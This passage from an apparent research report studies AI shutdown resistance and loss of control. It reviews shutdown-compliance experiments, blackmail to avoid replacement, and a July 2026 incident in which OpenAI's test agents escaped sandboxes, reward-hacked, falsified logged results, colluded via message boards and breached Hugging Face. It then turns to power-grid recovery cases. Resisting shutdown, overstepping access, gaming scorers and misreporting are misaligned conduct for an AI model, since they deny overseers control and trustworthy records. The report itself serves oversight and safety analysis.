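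The scenario was designed to give the model a motive and the means, and to leave few other ways to stop the replacement. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary office work. Newer models have also replaced all the models that Palisade and Anthropic tested.

### Models from 2026

The best figures for 2026 models come from *ShutdownMod*, by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026). They took recordings of AI agents doing software work, cut each one at a random point, inserted a request to stop, and had a model respond. The recordings came from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Seven models, 50 recordings from each of the three sources, six versions of the request and ten cut points made 63,000 tests.

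The model could also check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. Refusing, postponing or carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rates were 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

In a separate run, the team sent the same requests as plain text, which the agent had no way to verify. They also hid a stop order in files and query results that the agent was reading. A well-behaved agent should ignore a stop order found there. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

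| Model | Non-compliance, request verifiable | Non-compliance, plain request | Wrongly stopped by a hidden order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

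Without verification, there is a trade-off between ignoring hidden orders and obeying genuine requests. Fable 5 ignored nearly every hidden order but also carried on after 23% of genuine requests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both. A utility's own staff might fail to halt an agent that behaves like Fable 5, and an intruder could halt one that behaves like Gemini 3.1 Pro with a forged message. A stop channel that the agent can authenticate removes most of the problem, at least for these models.

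Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still did not stop. This happened in about 300 responses, or roughly one test in 200, based on the published percentages. Confusion about the available options may explain part of this, because in 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

The wording of the request also made a difference here, though with no consistent pattern except that a notice that the task had been cancelled produced the least non-compliance in all three sets. On Terminal-Bench, a message announcing a production outage and ordering the agent to stop had one of the highest non-compliance rates, 6.1%, and models that did not comply usually questioned whether the message was authentic. This wording is the closest to an infrastructure emergency. Some suspicion is reasonable, because a fraudulent order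 could also be urgent and come from an unfamiliar source.

Grok's results show that findings on older models are a poor guide to newer ones. When Palisade instructed models to allow shutdown, Grok 4 resisted the most, while Grok 4.6 was among the most compliant models tested by Biyani and colleagues. The two tests differ too much to measure the improvement, because Palisade's models faced a working shutdown mechanism and Biyani and colleagues only recorded what a model proposed to do next.

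Developers' own reports also leave unclear how often models resist shutdown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) describes an audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations. A second model scores each one on several dozen traits, including unprompted self-preservation. The scores are averaged over all scenarios, most of which have nothing to do with shutdown, so the self-preservation average could be low even if the model often resisted in the few that do. Anthropic uses the scores mainly to compare models.

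Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a "goal-guarding" evaluation in the card for the next version. This tests whether a model protects its goals from further training, which is related to resisting shutdown, but a model could guard its goals and still allow people to switch it off. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Neither of these newer models seems to have a published rate that can be compared with Palisade's or those in the table.

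Models may also protect each other. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, received orders that would shut down another AI. The researchers report that models defied such orders to protect the other system. If this finding holds up, it matters for any plan that uses one agent to remove another. But the fictional company in the study was called OpenBrain, like the AI company in the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, so a model could easily have recognized the setting as a story.

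### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for why a model resists shutdown in these experiments. The model may be trying to finish its task. Its instructions may not make clear whether the task or the shutdown comes first. It may be playing a role, or treating the situation as a test with a hidden solution. Or it may value its own continued operation.

Much of the evidence on causes comes from *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a write-up by a Google DeepMind team. The team rebuilt Palisade's setup and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. It used a much stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything other than immediately continuing into the shutdown as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in answers early. By that measure, Gemini complied in 7% of runs with no instruction about shutdown, 84% when the user's message said to allow it,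 and 100% when the message said that shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply. The explanation was needed because Gemini had sometimes gone silent, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown.

The table shows which changes to the experiments separate which explanations.

| Change to the test | What it separates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the model has handed in its work | Finishing the task from self-preservation | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always complied (Google DeepMind) |
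| Instructions rank shutdown above the task | Unclear instructions from a drive strong enough to override clear ones | The same three models always complied (Google DeepMind); Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs (Palisade) |
| The model also learns that it will be wiped and replaced | Self-preservation from unclear instructions | The same three models still always complied (Google DeepMind) |
| The replacement will pursue the same goal | Self-preservation from pursuing the goal | Many models still resorted to blackmail (Anthropic) |
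| The model can verify the stop request | Doubt about the request from finishing the task | Rates fell for most models, but some continued after verifying (Biyani and colleagues) |
| Researchers compare runs by whether the model judged the scenario real | Suspicion of a test from the rest | Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged a test (Anthropic) |

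These results make a strong drive for self-preservation unlikely in Palisade's setup. BlueDot's replication supports this, since o4-mini's resistance fell from about 15% to zero in 100 runs with wording modeled on DeepMind's. Zero in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 100 with up to about 3%, but both are far below the original rates.

The DeepMind team's third condition is a weak test of whether models prefer to survive. The team told models they would be wiped and replaced only after adding the clear instruction, when compliance was already 100%. A model with a mild preference for survival would still comply, because the explicit order would outweigh the preference. A better test would give models the same information in the version where Gemini complied 84% of the time and check whether compliance fell. The team accepts that a mild preference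 remains possible and argues that this environment is too noisy to detect one.

Unclear instructions can't easily explain all of the resistance. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs even after an instruction that directly addressed the conflict between shutdown and the task, which looks more like a strong push to finish. The reasons models gave in the tests by Biyani and colleagues give some support to this reading, though stated reasons may not be the real ones. A wish to keep existing was not among the main categories of reasons. On SWE-chat, about a quarter of non-compliant responses put the task first. After a warning about its budget, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious, and on SWE-bench, about half of the responses gave no reason.

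Anthropic's same-goal condition is probably the best evidence for self-preservation, because the replacement would have had the same goal as the original model. It still can't rule out role-play, because the scenario, with an affair revealed in company emails and a 5 p.m. deadline, resembles a thriller, and models have learned from many stories in which a threatened machine fights back.

Suspicion of a test is harder to assess because it can push behavior either way. In Anthropic's experiment, suspicion was associated with less blackmail. In the DeepMind team's version of the math test, Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle, which would be a reason to get around it. This came up in 33% of non-compliant runs without an instruction to allow shutdown and 89% of those with one. The team gives no figures for runs in which Gemini complied, so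 the suspicion may not have caused the non-compliance.

In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made behavior better or worse, as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Tests built from real work may reduce the awareness. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how much each transcript looked like a test, and the SWE-chat transcripts scored about the same as transcripts of real use.

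A model's belief that a situation is simulated may not make its behavior harmless. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to its task. In replications, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for infrastructure, where an agent could damage a real pump that it believes is simulated.

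### Do the results show widespread resistance?

Thorstad thinks most of Palisade's results could count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance. The paper argues against the strong claim that it is difficult to build a capable agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad has four objections to using Palisade's experiment to support that claim. The models weren't doing anything harmful. The experiment was a single study of a single task. The resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually unsafe. And clearer instructions removed the resistance in the DeepMind team's tests.

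The last two objections are hard to combine. The DeepMind team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, so their success is not evidence about Grok 4, the model Thorstad considers the main problem. Grok 4 was also not the only model that resisted, since o4-mini did so in nearly a quarter of runs despite an instruction to allow shutdown. Still, Thorstad has a fair point about the highest figures. In the runs with rates of 88% to 95%, models were told to finish and notified that a shutdown was coming, but they were not asked to accept it.

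Biyani and colleagues partly answer the objection about a single study by testing different models and tasks, using direct requests to stop. Their results don't clearly favor either side. Every model showed some non-compliance, but when the request was verifiable, four of the seven had rates of at most 1.1% on all three sets of tasks.

The best reply to Thorstad does not assume that models have a survival drive. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that the worrying part is the reasoning itself. If a model works out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal and acts on that, the same reasoning could lead it to other unwanted actions. Explicit instructions can block the cases that someone anticipated, but probably not all the others. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a model can protect one assigned task without any general tendency to preserve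 itself, and that following instructions plus this narrow reasoning fully accounts for the results.

Even if models resist shutdown only when it interrupts a task, that would be a problem for removing an AI from infrastructure. Models always complied when the shutdown came after the work was done, but an agent that keeps a town supplied with water would never finish its work, so every attempt to switch it off would recreate the conflict in Palisade's experiment. The concern also doesn't depend on Thorstad's strong claim. It requires only that some future systems will resist in some situations unless developers intervene substantially, which Thorstad doesn't expect critics to dispute.

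### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments was a loss of control in the sense that matters for policy, because the researchers could easily regain control and needed no fallback. Palisade tested models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the researchers could shut down from outside whatever the model did. Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that models proposed.

The tests measure what a model tries when it can interfere with its own shutdown. They do not show whether it could keep running while a utility's staff tried to shut it down, which depends on the model's access and on what people can disconnect without its cooperation. The researchers made one shutdown attempt and recorded the response, but real operators would keep trying different methods for hours or days.

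Biyani and colleagues also note that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. They tested only goals that appeared in the model's instructions, so their results can't show how a model would behave if it had acquired an unwanted goal in training.

No published shutdown test appears to use a simulated power grid, water plant or other industrial process. The robot dog test comes closest, but industrial equipment, unlike a patrol robot, often can't stop at any moment without consequences. An agent that received a stop order while filling a tank might be right to close the inlet valve first, yet Biyani and colleagues' scoring would count that as non-compliance. A useful test for infrastructure would have to distinguish a safe handover from stalling, perhaps by fixing in advance which steps the agent may complete and how long it has.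 It would also have to continue after the first shutdown, as the return of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests.

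## The OpenAI agents that regained access after a clean-up in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing regained internet access two days after the company had rebuilt a service they had taken over. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took more than eleven days to notice that the agents had regained access. The case is well documented, but it is only an analogy for critical infrastructure, because the agents never controlled any. They were looking for test answers and for ways to pass the test without solving it.

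### What the defenders saw

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had turned off some usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

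The problem began earlier, during training. OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident that on May 12 an agent left a note in an internal service that supplied software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By May 26 some agents had also used it to reach the internet. Around that time a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access.

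On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before the alert, and they kept using it until their activity overloaded the service late on July 4.

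On July 5, staff who were restoring the service after the outage found an account that nobody had authorized, along with other signs of an intruder with administrator access. In the first full response, they took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they knew about and built a fresh copy of the service. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

Early on July 8 an agent reached the internet again. The agents exploited weaknesses in the package service and then used login credentials that people had left exposed online. They had a new message board the same day. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and took private data and credentials.

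Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data. On July 19 an alert about odd account activity around the package service led OpenAI's responders to the agents. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

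The technical account includes a log of events, which gives these intervals (times are in UTC):

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sighting to first full response | About May 26 | July 5 | About 40 days |
| Clean-up to return | July 6, 01:16 | July 8, 00:06 | About 47 hours |
| Return to detection | July 8, 00:06 | July 19, 12:03 | About 11.5 days |
| Detection to stopping the first runs | July 19, 12:03 | July 19, 17:37 | About 5.5 hours |

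The 47 hours probably make the clean-up look better than it was, because the hacking tests were off for much of that time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the AI safety group Redwood Research. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the earliest transcripts from the restarted tests begin at about 21:00 on July 7, three hours before an agent got out. The fix did block three attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6, but it seems to have held mainly while few agents were trying to get past it.

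In the last interval in the table, the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stopped runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took full control of a machine and created a new administrator account.

### Why the first clean-up failed

The responders treated the problem as a compromised service and handled it well by that standard, with a clean replacement running less than six hours after they opened the incident. The rebuild also wiped the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the response did not know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

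The rebuild left the agents unchanged. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. New agents running on that model therefore had a tendency to look for a message board, even though the board was now empty. Many of them faced tasks they could not solve, which gave them a reason to look. Rebuilding from a known-good state works when the fault lies in the machine, but OpenAI reconnected the clean machine to the agents that had taken over the old one.

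Better information might have changed the decision to restart the tests. It would not have let the responders fix everything, because on July 8 the agents used a weakness that OpenAI did not know about. But someone who knew that many agents were searching for a way out and sharing what they found would have had good reason to keep the tests off, or to disconnect the package service from the internet, even with every known flaw repaired. OpenAI did both two weeks later.

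OpenAI staff already had much of this information. One team saw the messages in late May, and the staff who handled the June 27 alert saw them too. On July 5 the responders preserved the old service's storage, which presumably contained the messages. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and in August it was still reviewing how its staff had handled them.

### How Hugging Face removed them

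Hugging Face noticed the agents much sooner than OpenAI did. The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11, and the company cut off their access on July 13. It had already contained the attack when OpenAI called.

In its July 16 disclosure, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an "agentic security-research harness" running on an unknown model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It later published a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026).

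Hugging Face also used AI in its response. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, report that the company first turned to a model from a leading American lab, but the model's built-in limits on hacking tasks hindered the responders. It then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer such limits. A utility that expects to use AI in an emergency could run into the same problem, and would benefit from checking for it beforehand.

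To remove the agents, Hugging Face revoked their credentials. It also contacted Modal, a cloud provider, because the agents were working through a Modal customer's account. METR found that several agents noticed they had lost access. One saw error messages, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

The agents did not regain access after this removal, but Hugging Face may have been lucky in its timing. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but it suspects that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. By the time Hugging Face locked the agents out, far fewer were left to look for another way in.

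### The second clean-up

From July 19 OpenAI removed much more. The table compares its two attempts, using the five things that removal has to cover.

| What removal has to cover | First clean-up, July 5 to 7 | Second clean-up, from July 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Running agents | OpenAI paused a number of tests, then restarted them | OpenAI stopped the runs and blocked ExploitGym from starting |
| Copies of the model | They stayed in use | OpenAI shut down the model and its derivatives and moved the copies to restricted storage |
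| Accounts and credentials | Staff revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new jobs a shared one | Staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| Changed settings | Staff rebuilt one service | Staff began rebuilding a whole cluster of machines with its database and storage, and took the package service out of the environment |
| The job | Hacking tests resumed on July 7 | ExploitGym stayed off |

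Even then, OpenAI did not have a complete list of what it was removing. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 they found one more version still in use.

One AI can also inherit access from another. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had removed only the research model, the key material would still have worked for the next agent that found it. In a utility, the equivalent might be a password that one vendor's agent saved in a shared folder and another vendor's agent later found.

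OpenAI could remove the agents this thoroughly because nobody outside the company depended on their work. It reports no effect on customers. The clean-up slowed its research, but OpenAI did not need to keep anything running by hand while the tests were off. A water company that relied on an agent in its operations would need a fallback before it could do the same.

### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI traces the behavior to four patterns: cheating, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating through unapproved channels, and adopting other agents' goals.

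This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, or finding an unintended way to earn a high score. OpenAI found that it had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded some of it.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that they had solved. Some of the tasks probably had no legitimate solution, and the agents rarely gave up.

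OpenAI gives an example of goals spreading between agents. One agent was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems when it reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and went ahead. Other agents refused to take part, and one blocked a plan to email a dataset's owner.

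METR's investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) first described the agents as pursuing test solutions held by Hugging Face. METR corrected this account, finding that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. The break-in did not improve their scores. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, about 60 were mainly looking for information about the scoring and about 30 for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These numbers are rough because an AI sorted the agents and METR had little time to check the results.

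Nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents were trying to preserve themselves. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others. One of them agreed to an experiment after another agent asked whether it would accept "permadeath." The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with more computing budget left. Stopping any single agent would have achieved little, because the work continued through the board. A shutdown test that only checks whether an agent lets itself be switched off would not detect that the work can continue without it.

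None of the agents told a human what was happening. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that considered doing so.

Anyone reconstructing such an incident may not be able to rely on the transcripts. METR found at least 96 in which agents had falsified the recorded result of a command. The cases it found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received. An operator who relies on logs to undo an agent's changes would want to store those logs where the agent cannot reach them.

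METR details the limits of its assessment. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which ended on July 13, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped OpenAI validate key findings, but METR did not check OpenAI's account of either clean-up.

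### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI now runs automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. The most concrete change is that OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company was also working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

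The rule would probably have helped on July 19, when 5.5 hours passed before anyone stopped a run. It is less clear whether it would have helped on June 27, when the responders understood what had set off the alert and still saw no need to stop. Under the new rule they should have paused the run, because the alert was real, but staff could easily dismiss an alert about hacking as a false alarm during a test of hacking ability.

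OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company refined its monitoring methods after the incident using what it had learned about these agents.

The company also promised that its response plan will specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. This addresses the failures of May and June more directly than the deadline does, because both times staff noticed the behavior but nobody stopped it.

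OpenAI has paused training twice since the incident. In August it suspended reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results) on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to strengthen and test its security. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another case in which a research model gained limited internet access, evidently through a route the new controls had not closed.

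In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The system should stop an agent wherever its tools run, as long as the model itself runs on OpenAI's computers. It does not delete accounts the agent has created or recover credentials it has taken.

The 35 seconds also begin only when someone gives the order. In August, OpenAI aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to judge the alert. If both steps took the full time, the halt itself would account for about 1% of the total. In July, the agents had been back online for more than eleven days before any alert led OpenAI to them. These intervals support the argument in Verma (2026), *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, that the ability to detect loss of control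 has not kept pace with what AI can do.

### Loss of control, and the word "rogue"

Whether this was loss of control again depends on the definition. The incident meets the EU Code's definition, read literally, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. It also meets the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because the agents went far outside their assigned task.

The case probably does not meet either version of the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. Nobody was controlling the agents between July 8 and July 19, but OpenAI had a clear way to regain control, which was to stop the runs. It did so once it understood the problem, at a real but not extreme cost. RAND's definition requires potentially catastrophic results, and nobody has shown that these were likely, although someone who wanted to cause damage could have done far more with the stolen credentials.

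OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and presents it as evidence that loss-of-control incidents are now possible, without saying that this was one. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, expressed a stronger personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling it a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

Two members of the US Congress pointed to the incident when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. Under the bill, large developers would need a way to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They would also have to report certain events, including loss of control, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that this applies only to events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing." The July incident began inside a structured test, so a developer could argue that it had no duty to report it.

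Many headlines called the agents rogue, and several critics object to the word. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) says the word unhelpfully describes software as if it were human and hides more important issues. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, wants to separate what the models did from what the system around them permitted. The security expert Marcus Hutchins criticized OpenAI's disclosure, telling the news outlet Straight Arrow that it was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*).

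The critics have a good case on responsibility, because calling the agents rogue draws attention away from OpenAI's choices. OpenAI gave the agents a hacking test that included apparently impossible tasks, ran it without the usual safeguards, and let a run continue after an alert. In OpenAI's later experiments, adding the standing instructions and software that surround its public models cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

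The agents went beyond their assigned tasks without direction from any person. Some recognized that the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway. Others stopped working on their own tasks, and one of them noted, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

The choice of word could also affect how people respond. In July 2026, new agents had a reason to look for another way out as long as OpenAI kept assigning the unsolved tasks, so the list of those tasks was the more useful thing to check. Someone who pictures a rogue AI might instead search for a program that is hiding to save itself.

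## Power grids that lost control and recovered: Ukraine, Poland, Spain and Portugal

OpenAI could stop its tests in July 2026, but a power company that loses control of its equipment has to keep electricity flowing while it deals with the cause, or restore it afterwards. In Ukraine in 2015 and in Poland in 2025, people attacked the systems that control the grid. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all power without any attacker. No AI held control in any of these cases, so they are only analogies for an AI that resists removal, but they are direct evidence about recovery, including how much people can do by hand.

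### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. They opened breakers at substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The three attacks began within half an hour of each other. The US government later attributed them to Russian state actors.

Most of the public detail comes from two investigations. ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial control systems, published *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). It relies on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organizations because the team could not check the technical evidence itself. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) is by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's center for sharing threat information.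 SANS had seen some of the technical evidence and considered the basic account confirmed.

The investigators disagree about how many substations the three companies lost. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 and suspect that the true number is higher. They also report that one company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 (seven at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts), so the total must be more than 27. ICS-CERT puts it at more than 50.

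Dispatchers' keyboards and mice no longer worked, so they watched on their own screens as the attackers opened the breakers. They had lost control but could still see what was happening. The attackers then wiped workstations and servers, which took away much of that view as well. They also changed passwords, which kept staff out of important systems during the recovery.

The longest-lasting damage was to the small substation devices that relay commands from the control center. ICS-CERT reports that even the manufacturer could not repair them, so the companies had to replace them. Until the replacements arrived, a dispatcher with a working computer and the right password could not remotely close a breaker at an affected substation. This is loss of control by MITRE's definition because it continued after the interference ended. A backup control center, which some rules require, would not have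 helped there because its commands would have gone through the same broken devices.

The companies switched to manual operation. A breaker has its own operating mechanism, so someone in the substation can usually close it with local controls, without a command from the control center. The crew still needs to know which lines are safe to energize and in what order, which normally means talking to a dispatcher. That was harder than usual in Ukraine because one company lost all internal phone contact with its regional offices and substations, and a flood of calls to another company's call center interfered with its internal coordination.

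Kyivoblenergo's substations were off for three hours, and SANS and E-ISAC describe the outages as a whole as lasting several hours. Recovery was so quick partly because the attack reached only the regional distribution networks. The high-voltage grid and the power stations were still running, so electricity was available on the supply side of each open breaker.

The destruction of the communication devices may have helped slightly. It stopped dispatchers from sending commands to those substations, but it should also have stopped the attackers from remotely reopening breakers that crews had closed. An AI that wanted to keep control of a substation would have no reason to cut its own connection, so the operators would have to cut it themselves before they could rely on the breakers staying closed.

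Restoring normal operations took much longer than restoring power. Kyivoblenergo's outage lasted three hours, but CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a public alert from February 25, 2016, notes that all three companies were still running "under constrained operations." ICS-CERT repeated this on March 7, 75 days after the attack. Neither source gives an end date or explains exactly what the constraints were, but the loss of the communication devices suggests that at least some substations still lacked normal remote control.

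The companies also could not be sure that the attackers had gone. SANS and E-ISAC believe the intruders had been in the networks for more than six months before the outage. ICS-CERT found that Ukrainian organizations kept receiving emails carrying malicious software until at least January 20, 2016, four weeks after the power came back, but it could not establish whether the same people sent them. In one case the intruders began by creating accounts for themselves, as OpenAI's agents also did. ICS-CERT thinks monitoring could have revealed those accounts weeks before the attack.

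### Poland, December 2025

The attacks in Poland took place on the morning and afternoon of December 29, 2025, in cold, snowy weather. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, two plants that produce both heat and electricity, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, describes the attacks as purely destructive and compares them to arson. No customer lost heat or power as a result.

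At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged equipment in the substations that connect each farm to the grid. These substations normally have no staff, and a controller in each one sends data to the regional grid operator and receives its commands. Once the attackers had disabled these controllers, the grid operators could no longer monitor the farms or control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity because the turbines and solar panels did not need continuous instructions from outside.

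The farms kept running because they could operate independently, but CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well. The analyses it cites found that the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped at once, because their combined output was small enough for the rest of the system to replace. A shutdown would therefore have had little effect on customers.

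Restoring remote control required substantial repairs. At most of the farms the substation controllers were stuck in a restart loop, and at others they had lost all their files. At every farm the attackers also reset the devices that link equipment to the grid operator and gave them new passwords and unusable network addresses. Some operator screens lost their data. In two cases, protective relays shut down and would not restart. This was more dangerous than losing a communication link, because relays disconnect equipment during a fault, and a farm running without one has less protection.

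The larger heat and power plant supplies heat to almost half a million people. Its security software detected that a program had begun overwriting files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly different version, which also failed.

The attackers got further at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that at about 7:00 a.m. the attackers stopped several industrial controllers and set passwords that prevented staff from restarting or reprogramming them. The steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down. At about 7:30 the staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups, and the plant was soon running again. Heating networks hold a lot of hot water and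 cool slowly, which may have given the staff some time.

The attackers remained active in the plant's network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the staff began their recovery. This is a clear example of restoring a service without removing whoever disrupted it. The staff did not know they were taking a risk, because contractors were on site for maintenance and the staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake. Intruders who were still connected could have stopped the controllers a second time, and an AI that treated every repair as an obstacle probably would have done so.

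CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. It took more than three months to work out what had happened, partly because the factory reset had permanently erased the controllers' logs. If a utility removing an AI wipes a controller and reloads a known-good program, it gets rid of any unwanted settings but also destroys the record of what the AI changed, which staff may need in order to find changes elsewhere. If there is time, staff can avoid this by copying the logs before the reset.

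The intruders had also reached the plant through equipment at a wind farm that belonged to someone else. Even if the plant's staff had known about this route, they could only have disconnected the plant's end of it.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes the panel's 472-page final report.

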